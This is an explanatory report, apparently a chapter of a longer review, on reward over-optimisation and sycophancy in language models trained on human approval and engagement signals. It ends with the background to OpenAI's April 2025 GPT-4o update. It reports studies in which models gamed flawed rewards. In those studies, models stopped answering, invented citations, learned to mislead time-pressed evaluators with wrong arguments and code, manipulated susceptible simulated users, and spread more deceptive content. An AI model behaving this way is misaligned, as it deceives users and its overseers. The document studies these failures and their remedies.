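If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases it by only about 40%. Another 10% would take more than 4 million comparisons. The theory also implies that a developer with ten times as much data can benefit from only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. The theory describes how high the peak can be but not the decline after it, because it assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the data. Optimising such a proxy past the peak brings no benefit but does no damage. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual language model training to future work.

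### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, measured the effect of a much cruder proxy. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter language model, on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was right. Training sampled eight answers to each question and made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

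The smoothed proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions outside the training set fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Guessing would have scored about 50%. Accuracy fell because the model mostly stopped giving answers, not because it forgot the law or learned to prefer wrong answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted "yes" or "no" fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, which accounts for the whole drop. The model was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it still answered, compared with 55.6% before training, but this sample is too small to show that its legal ability survived.

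The answers may be missing simply because responses were cut off. The researchers had limited each response to 256 tokens and told the model to put its answer at the end. The proxy rewarded length well beyond that limit, so responses grew until they averaged about 250 tokens in the second half of training, and many probably ran out of room before reaching the answer. Sahoo and Shenk say that they cannot yet distinguish this from a learned tendency not to commit to an answer. They also offer a proof that never answering is optimal under such a proxy. However, a long response that ends with an answer would receive exactly the same reward as one that doesn't, so the proof shows only that the proxy gives the model no reason to answer.

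Sahoo and Shenk compare their run to the curve that Gao and colleagues found, but they did not observe its initial improvement. On a smaller test set, accuracy was 50.0% after 15 training steps, 44.0% after 30 and 33.3% after 45. This looks more like a reward that was wrong from the start than over-optimisation in the strict sense. It was also a single run, with a reward that few developers would use on its own. The run is still informative because the reward score rose smoothly throughout, even though the model ended up nearly useless for its task.

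### Penalties and early stopping

The simplest remedy is to optimise less, either by strengthening the KL penalty or by stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues found no real difference between the two. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty, so the penalty made the run settle earlier but did not improve the answers at a given distance. It did raise the proxy score at that distance, which made the results look better than they were. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

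Both remedies can prevent the decline, but neither raises the peak, and the developer still has to know where the peak is. A model trained with a strong penalty can still learn the wrong things. Rafailov and colleagues found that models kept closer to their starting point relied more on length, which is one of the easiest features to learn from the comparisons. Over-optimisation continued after they corrected for length, and may have become worse. If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can exploit them while diverging very little from its starting point.

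### Ensembles and worst-case scores

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers whose scores differ between them. Suppose three reward models score a sound answer at 0.62, 0.60 and 0.64, and a flattering one at 0.70, 0.45 and 0.50. A developer who used only the first model would select the flattering answer. A developer who used the lowest score for each answer would select the sound one, by 0.60 to 0.45. A less strict rule uses the average score minus a penalty for disagreement between the scores.

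In 2023, researchers tried both rules in a set-up modelled on that of Gao and colleagues. They found that the rules almost removed the decline under best-of-n sampling and reduced it under reinforcement learning. But ensembles only help with errors that the models don't share. If all three models had learned from labellers who liked flattery, they might give a flattering answer 0.70, 0.69 and 0.71, and the lowest score would still be too high. Jacob Eisenstein and others concluded in another 2023 paper, which Aouad and colleagues cite, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking." Ensembles also cost more, because the developer has to train and run several models.

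Robust optimisation works in a similar way but needs only one reward model. The developer specifies how wrong each score might be and then optimises for the worst case. The allowance for error has to vary between answers, because a constant one would not change the ranking. Subtracting more from the scores of answers unlike any in the comparison data makes training less likely to favour rare, extravagant answers. Aouad and colleagues mention a theoretical result that training on a pessimistic reward estimate can succeed where training on the ordinary estimate fails, provided the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough.

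Too much pessimism can also lead to poor choices. Suppose one answer certainly has a quality of 0.50, while another could be anywhere between 0.45 and 0.95. The worst-case rule selects the first. Another rule minimises the worst-case regret, meaning the most that the developer could lose by not choosing the other answer. Selecting the first answer risks a regret of 0.45 and selecting the second risks only 0.05, so this rule selects the second. Wang, Liu and Blanchet use regret in their 2026 paper on robust learning from human feedback. Both rules depend on the developer's estimate of how wrong the scores could be, which is unlikely to include a bias that nobody suspects. Pessimism at one stage of training may also cause problems at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox*, a 2026 paper by Sahoo and others, reports in its subtitle that conservative training on existing data amplifies reward hacking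 when the model later continues to learn from its own answers.

### Capping parts of the reward

Many rewards are weighted sums of components, and one component can dominate once it becomes easy to increase. A developer can limit this by capping each component at the level where increasing it further stops being useful. Rafailov and colleagues list constrained RLHF, a 2024 method by Moskovitz and others, among the attempts to reduce exploitation during reinforcement learning.

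In Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment, the proxy capped the reward for length at about 308 words, but responses that filled the token limit had fewer than 200, so the model could never reach the point where writing more stopped raising its score. Sahoo and Shenk recommend setting the cap below the length that fits within the token limit and asking for the answer first. They also suggest penalising responses that don't give an answer, or rewarding correct ones. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 on their proxy, and the long responses late in training scored about 1.0, so a reward for correctness would have to exceed 2 points for a short correct answer to compete. They have not tested any of these changes.

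Caps also leave the components open to exploitation. After training, the researchers extracted 12 case names from the model's responses to 84 questions. An automatic check accepted all 12 because they had the form of a plausible case name, although five were the same unexplained *Boxx v. Long*. Counting only citations that appear in a case-law database would be a better measure. No such database exists for a component such as "users like the answer", and the developer can find the right cap only by measuring quality in some other way.

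### Fresh comparisons

Since a reward model becomes unreliable when the language model moves away from the answers it learned from, developers can collect comparisons of the new answers and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If the developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same in each round, the gold score becomes

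R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The improvement over a single round is βd log k. With the illustrative constants used above for reinforcement learning, two rounds would raise the score at d = 4.06 from 1.01 to about 1.72. The formula also implies that the peak score and the value of d at which it occurs are both proportional to the number of rounds, so three rounds would triple the best achievable score. Gao and colleagues said that the formula must break down when the rounds become too many or too short.

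Later simulations gave less encouraging results. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which also used a gold reward model, found that over-optimisation diminished from one round to the next, but that the improvements began to level off after three rounds. The most robust procedure was to restart from the original language model in each round and train it against the latest reward model, instead of continuing from the previous round's result, though this left less freedom to optimise. Restarting discards the gains from earlier training, but presumably also any faults that training had introduced.

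Retraining the reward model on new labels corrects errors that the labellers can see. If they prefer a flattering answer in the first round, they will probably prefer one in the third, and the new reward model will learn the same preference from more data. In simulations, the gold model that supplies the new labels is right by definition, so they cannot show how serious this problem is with human labellers.

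### Judges outside the training loop

All of these remedies work better if the developer can tell when quality has started to fall, which requires a measure that training does not optimise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of tasks with independent judgements of quality and regularly checking how well the proxy agrees with them. If the agreement weakens while the average proxy score rises, the developer no longer has the original reason to trust the proxy. The tasks also need updating, because a fixed set gradually becomes less representative of what people use the model for.

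The measure of decline has to rely on different features from the proxy. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to flag responses that sounded more authoritative than they deserved to. It used the same features as their proxy and depended mostly on length, so after training nearly every response scored close to the maximum and the score was useless as a warning. Reference labels can also be faulty. Wahi describes a production system in which corrupted labels led an automated process to delete correct compliance rules.

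For a general assistant, the obvious independent measure is human judgement, ideally from people who did not supply the training comparisons and have enough time to check whether an answer is true. Its main drawback is cost, which led Gao and colleagues to use a gold model. At 2,400 comparisons per checkpoint, evaluating ten checkpoints would take 24,000. A developer could reduce the number of human comparisons by using model judges for most checkpoints and people for the few that matter most, such as the release candidate. More comparisons will not help if the evaluators have the same weaknesses as the original labellers. For example, an evaluator who sees one pleasant answer at a time may approve of each without noticing that the model now praises everything.

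### What a developer could know by early 2025

By the beginning of 2025, a developer who followed the published research had good reason not to treat a rising reward as evidence of rising quality. Stiennon and colleagues had published evidence of the decline in 2020, and by 2024 others had found it both with and without a separate reward model. Researchers also knew that a KL penalty could delay the decline without necessarily improving the result, and that ensembles could miss errors shared by all their members.

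The same developer could not have calculated in advance where a new model would peak. The constants in the formulas depend on the reward model and its data, and estimating them requires measuring gold scores. Each published curve came from a single reward model, on instructions or summaries. A company could not use these curves to predict the effect of adding a new signal, such as users' thumbs up, to a mixture of existing ones, because the addition changes the proxy and requires new measurements.

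But developers could take practical precautions without knowing the constants. They could save the model at intervals, have independent people compare the saved versions, and release an earlier one if the later ones were worse. When adding a new signal, they could also consider which bad answers it was likely to reward and test for those specifically. OpenAI did not test specifically for flattery before the April 2025 update.

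Research since then has mainly added detail. The 2025 simulations suggest that a few rounds of retraining bring most of the benefit, and Aouad and colleagues have given reasons to expect slow returns from collecting more comparisons. Independent evaluation remains just as necessary, and both results rest on gold models whose preferences stay fixed and are correct by definition. Users' reactions can change and can be wrong, so experiments with gold models don't show what a language model learns when those reactions are part of its reward.

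## What models learn when approval or engagement is the reward

Models can learn to exploit people's mistakes, just as they learn to exploit a reward model's. What they learn depends on which human reactions the developer uses as the proxy reward. Companies have tried paid raters' comparisons of two answers and, in live products, whether users give a thumbs up, keep talking, or come back the next day.

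### What raters choose

Sycophancy means putting agreement, flattery or validation ahead of the truth or the user's own interests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

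To test whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which raters had marked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these labels correctly predicted the raters' choices for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to choose an answer.

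No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Optimisation can greatly amplify a preference this small. Suppose agreement earned the full six points, so that raters chose an agreeing answer 56% of the time over a correction that was equally good in other ways. A Bradley–Terry reward model would score the agreeing answer log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24, higher. If the starting model agreed half the time, the best policy under a KL penalty would agree 92% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.05.

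Answers differ in more than whether they agree with the user, and a good correction can score higher than a sycophantic answer. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also tended to choose the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This was a severe test, because the researchers selected each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096.

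In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) graded answers in three datasets by whether the user's claim deserved agreement, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between answers from two models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

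These averages combine very different results. When users made false claims about morals or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters disfavoured it by 2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. They add that a model trained on many examples of even well-deserved agreement may learn that agreement in general earns reward.

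Replacing the raters with an automated judge may not solve the problem. The same team selected values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model with a judge whose scoring instructions emphasised one of these values, and another with a judge whose instructions suppressed it. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the value had raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points relative to suppressing it. Among values chosen at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it.

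### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing and the correcting answers. For the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β, the share that agrees is

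p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

The probability of agreement after training is higher than p if m₁ exceeds m₀ and lower if m₁ is less than m₀. If m₁ is twice m₀, a model that agreed 30% of the time will agree 46% of the time after training, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 2% of the time. A model that reliably corrects the user therefore changes little under light optimisation. Under stronger optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average.

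The researchers also measured how often real reward models score agreement above correction. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's false belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

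Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects when they optimised against Claude 2's reward model. Best-of-n sampling made an earlier Claude model less likely to repeat users' mistakes, while the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 made the model more likely to repeat them. This may be because the reward favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others, so that the overall effect depends on the mix of prompts and on what the starting model tends to answer. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so human comparisons cannot be its only cause.

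Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting β · log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every agreeing answer wherever m₁ exceeds m₀. This penalty is just large enough to keep agreement at its starting level. Applying it requires a detector for agreement with false beliefs, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's errors too.

They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, since someone with a false belief tends to prefer the answer that shares it. They have not tested this, but if they are right, feedback from live users would be especially prone to the bias, because those users normally judge answers to their own questions. The Chatbot Arena votes on false moral claims fit the conjecture, since visitors there vote on their own prompts, but the three datasets differ in many other ways.

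### Convincing without being correct

Besides flattering people, a model could win approval by persuading them that its wrong answers are right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training could make a model better at this, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a different model of the same size wrote programs.

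For the questions, they trained against two reward models in separate runs, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of answers and arguments of this kind. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge answers the model gave before and after training, without telling them which were which. The evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

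| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. After training, the question-answering models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Wrong programs became harder to read and better at passing the evaluators' own tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3%. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not taking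 less care.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

In the reading task, evaluators had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Hardly anyone can read that fast, so they had to rely on the model's argument. People with more time would presumably have caught more errors, but many chatbot users check answers less carefully than these evaluators did and aren't paid to be right. The result also weakens human evaluation as a safeguard, because a developer who asked people to compare the models before and after training could have concluded in good faith that training had helped.

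### Hearts and thumbs

User signals are data on how people react to a deployed model. They come from the people the product is meant to serve, and a popular product generates far more of them than a company could buy from raters. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper from Meta, describes a reward model that predicts how likely users are to give an answer a "love" reaction. Across ten past updates to the language model, the predicted and actual rates of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95. With only ten updates, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.8, which is still strong.

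The correlation shows that the reward model can predict love reactions, but not whether those reactions indicate good answers. Because the test used past updates, it also cannot show whether the predictions would stay accurate under heavy optimisation. The paper reports that love reactions correlate with long-term user retention, which counts in their favour. It also warns that using this reward alone would give too much weight to positive tone, and recommends separate checks on helpfulness and factual accuracy.

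*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account of how Meta improved a model over 15 versions. The model plays AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was engagement, meaning how often and how much people use the product. The main reward model learned from trained annotators, who ranked answers by how engaging they were.

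The team A/B tested each new version, giving different versions to random groups of users and comparing their behaviour. It measured breadth, the average share of periods in which a person used the product at all, and depth, the amount of use among those who did. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved engagement. Version 14, for example, increased breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

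Version 12 was the exception, a case of over-optimisation in a live product, judged by the company's own goal of engagement. On prompts from users, the reward model scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for typical successful versions. But breadth rose by only 0.05%, and depth fell by 2.9%. On prompts from internal testing, the new answers won only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that they had optimised too hard against the reward model, and they now aim to keep the reward-model win rate below 65%.

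The team also chose not to use predicted thumbs up as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the prediction favoured pleasantries. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy OpenAI reported in ChatGPT. Users also tended to give a thumbs up after a concrete answer but not after a clarifying question, so the prediction favoured wordy answers over useful questions. Instead, the team used predictions of thumbs up and of continued conversation as additional scores when selecting answers for the model to imitate.

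These tests do not show whether the more engaging versions were better for users. Nie and colleagues list main response metrics for features such as emoji, refusals and a preachy tone, but not for flattery or users' well-being. They count a rise in the share of answers with positive sentiment, from about 45% to 60%, as an improvement.

### Longer conversations and return visits

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The company was open about wanting to keep its users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) call retention the overall metric that commercial companies will often aim to optimise. They used best-of-n sampling, in which a small reward model chose among four responses from a 6-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on novels. They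 did not train the chatbot itself on engagement.

The reward model learned from users' behaviour. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and a third whether both would happen. The company tested each version on a separate group of new users for thirty days and compared these groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model.

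| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in requests for a new reply | Change in retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continued conversation made conversations much longer, but rewarding accepted replies raised retention twice as much. Each retention figure has a reported uncertainty of about 4.5 points. Rewarding time spent may therefore be a poor choice for a company that wants people to return.

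*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of the chatbot Zo, found that the 10% of users with the most sessions had fewer exchanges in each, and the 10% with the longest sessions had fewer sessions. This is only a correlation, so it does not show that long conversations drive people away. Perhaps some people prefer one long talk and others a daily chat.

Engagement also depends on factors unrelated to an answer's content. Delaying replies by one second shortened Chai's conversations by 3%, and delaying them by two seconds shortened them by 6%. Star ratings had a different weakness, because users gave 84.3% of rated replies the maximum of four stars, so a top rating carried little information. Selecting replies likely to get four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, while avoiding replies likely to get one star lengthened them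 by 8.7%.

Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk for longer and come back because they enjoy the conversation. This is reasonable for entertainment, but their experiments measured only how long people talked and whether they came back.

### A few susceptible users

A reward averaged over users can encourage harm to a small group. Suppose 99% of users give a thumbs up to 60% of honest answers and 20% of manipulative ones. The other 1% are susceptible, and give a thumbs up to 40% of honest answers and 90% of manipulative ones. A model that is honest with everyone gets a thumbs up 59.8% of the time. One that manipulates everyone gets 20.7%, so training will discourage general manipulation. But a model that manipulates only the susceptible users gets 60.3%, the highest of the three rates.

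A model can target susceptible users only if the conversation reveals who they are, which it often might. Someone may mention being lonely, or say that nobody else understands them. Targeting would also be hard to detect. If 1% of users were susceptible, a reviewer who read 200 random conversations would find about two with such users. If the starting model manipulated these users one time in a thousand and the trained model always did, the KL divergence between the two models would be about 6.9 nats on these users' prompts, but this would add only 0.07 nats to the average over all prompts.

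*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that, in experiments with simulated users, models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate the few users who were susceptible. The experiments show that training can produce such a strategy when the feedback rewards it, but not how often this would happen in a real product, because the users were simulated.

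Models already adapt their agreement to the user without such training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on prompts that invited inappropriate agreement, and found that putting a profile of the user directly before the question made such agreement about 7 percentage points more common. An assistant that remembers its users may therefore be more likely to tell them what they want to hear.

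Competition for an audience can have similar effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. Disinformation there nearly tripled, but it could still be a small share of posts if it was rare to begin with. These problems appeared even when the researchers told the models to remain truthful. Like the simulated users above, these audiences might be easier to fool than real ones, which might also punish a liar once they found out.

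### What people prefer and what is good for them

User feedback may not correct flattery, because people can prefer flattering answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* and published in *Science* in 2026. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic answers made people less inclined to act for the benefit of others, but participants rated these answers as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

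Training on these participants' ratings would therefore have rewarded the sycophantic model. Training on return visits might have too, although people who say they are willing to return do not always do so, and these experiments did not follow participants for months to see whether the appeal wore off.

People may also fail to recognise sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 participants worked on problem-solving tasks with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Only seven noticed a difference and described it in terms related to sycophancy. Others blamed themselves, including one who thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternative ideas because they had not asked open-ended questions.

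Yet participants in that study reported improving more and being more engaged in the task with the less sycophantic chatbot. The evidence is weak, since the sample was small and both differences only just reached statistical significance, but it suggests that flattery appeals less to people who are trying to get something done than to people who want support in a quarrel.

Research on social media has compared engagement more directly with what people say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited the Twitter algorithm that ranked posts by expected engagement. Compared with showing the newest posts first, the algorithm amplified emotional posts hostile to people on the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political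 posts the algorithm chose.

Milli and colleagues also examined a ranking based on users' stated preferences. The posts it selected expressed less anger and hostility, but it may have favoured posts that agreed with the user's views. Asking people what they want could therefore bring back the bias towards agreement found among raters.

One explanation for the gap between engagement and stated preferences is that a person can want different things at different times. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) connects such inconsistent preferences with engagement optimisation, and cites a study of online DVD rentals called *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*. Someone may plan to use a chatbot for twenty minutes of Spanish practice and then spend two hours complaining to it about work. The log records two hours of engagement, but only the user can judge whether they were worthwhile, and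 that judgement may depend on when they are asked.

### How the signals compare

Each signal can rise for good or bad reasons. A rating records how the user feels on reading an answer, so it favours pleasant answers. A choice between two answers is more informative, because the person has to compare them even when both are pleasant, but they may not be able to tell which is true. Absorbing and frustrating conversations can both increase time spent. Return visits also reflect what happened after the conversation, including whether the advice worked, but rewarding them encourages dependence as well as usefulness.

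| Signal | Good reason for a high score | Bad reason for a high score | What the signal can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating or reaction | The answer helped | Warm tone, flattery, a friendly goodbye | Errors that appear later |
| Choice between two answers | The chosen answer is better | Agreement, length, a persuasive argument | Errors the judge cannot check, and faults common to both answers |
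| Time spent | The user is learning or enjoying the conversation | Padding, slow progress, difficulty stopping | Quick solutions |
| Return visits | Earlier answers proved useful | Habit, dependence, lack of alternatives | Problems solved for good |

Combining reward signals, like combining reward models in an ensemble, helps only where their errors differ. In Chai's experiment, user retention was highest when the reward combined whether users continued the conversation and whether they accepted the reply. But flattery can raise all four signals, so combining them may not prevent it.

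### When returning is a sign of value

There is still a good case for trusting return visits. People who come back have had time to find out how the last answer turned out, unlike a rater with three minutes or a user who clicks a thumbs up straight away. They also choose to spend time, and sometimes money, when they could go elsewhere. A company that overrides their choices with its own idea of what is good for them may build a patronising product. The Chai results offer some support for this view, because selecting replies that users accepted brought more people back than selecting replies that kept them talking.

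The case for using approval or engagement as the reward is strongest when users can see whether an answer was right. If a chatbot writes code that does not run, the programmer soon finds out and may switch to a competitor. Return visits from programmers are therefore fair evidence that the code works, but weaker evidence that it is secure, since a security flaw may go unnoticed for years.

Approval and engagement are weaker evidence of good advice when the advice is personal. Suppose a chatbot assures a woman that a quarrel was entirely her sister's fault. She feels better, does not call her sister, and comes back the next week to talk about how distant the family has become. She never sees what would have happened if the chatbot had suggested an apology. The bad advice brought the company a second visit that a successful apology might have prevented.

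Return visits are even harder to interpret when people use a chatbot for companionship, because the conversation may itself be the benefit. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening may be getting what they want or may be giving up chances to meet other people, and the return rate is the same in both cases. It is better evidence of value if the person has other company available and can stop without distress.

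An A/B test shows only the net result of these effects. If a new model raises the share of users who return the next day from 40% to 44%, better answers might have added two percentage points and growing dependence three, while one point was lost because the model solved some users' problems for good. To separate the effects, the company could ask a sample of users some weeks later whether the advice had worked, or check whether the extra visits came mainly from a small group of very heavy users.

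## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, from reward signal to withdrawal

By the spring of 2025 OpenAI was using most of these signals. It trained ChatGPT partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and on users' choices between two answers, and its product team tracked how many people came back each day and week. Most of what the public knows about the April update comes from two accounts the company published within a week of starting to withdraw it, and from employees who spoke to reporters later that year. These sources agree on the outline of events but differ on how clearly the company's testers had identified the fault.

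### Concerns at OpenAI before the update

OpenAI employees had argued about the emotional pull of chatbots five years earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously, for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that in 2020 Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, was using OpenAI's language model, and many users fell in love with their chatbots. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts.

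Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicide and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues thought it risky to let Replika use the model, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

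Krueger told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back had presented risks, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She said this in 2025, when the outcome was known, but the Replika debate took place in memos and on Slack, so a written record should exist to check her claim against. The reported debate was about dependence and dangerous advice to vulnerable people. In 2021 a researcher described the more specific risk of "sycophant models", that a model trained for approval would flatter. By 2023 Sharma and colleagues had found sycophancy in OpenAI's assistants.

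OpenAI began tracking return visits in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company to count how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the Times that this was controversial because some colleagues did not see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the product team.

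Users' preferences had by then also become important in training. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that a shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o so sycophantic. People involved in the training told them that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI called training on their choices "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily in this way did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept relying on user feedback in later updates, even though some employees had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe, by which they may not have meant sycophancy.

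In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT carried out the company's first study of how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being. They analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since people who are already lonely or unwell may talk to a chatbot more. The researchers published the results in March 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers considered prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but were unsure how strongly to urge the product team to do it. Some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous, and the idea was not pursued for months.

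Also in March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few deputies and asked them to look into them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails made the company aware of behaviour it had not seen before.

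By then, the company's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, included a rule against sycophancy. Fortune quoted the rule, which states that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them".

### What went into the update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. For each update, engineers tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined those they wanted into a single model and evaluated it. The April changes included better use of user feedback, better memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

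One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not explain what the primary signal was or how much the changes had weakened it.

An invented example shows how separate tests could miss such an effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.30 points above a flattering one. The developer adds a thumbs signal that scores the flattering answer 0.50 points higher, and gives it a quarter of the total weight. The honest answer still leads, by 0.75 × 0.30 − 0.25 × 0.50, or 0.10 points. A second change adds 0.15 to the flattering answer's total score, after weighting. The honest answer also leads if the developer makes only this second change. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.05. If the starting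 model flatters half the time and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.05, the best policies are as follows.

| Changes to the reward | Lead of the honest answer | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.2% |
| Second change only | 0.15 | 5% |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.10 | 12% |
| Both | −0.05 | 73% |

If the developer added up the separate effects, it would expect flattery in about 16% of answers. The combined effect is much larger because the share of flattering answers depends exponentially on the difference between the scores.

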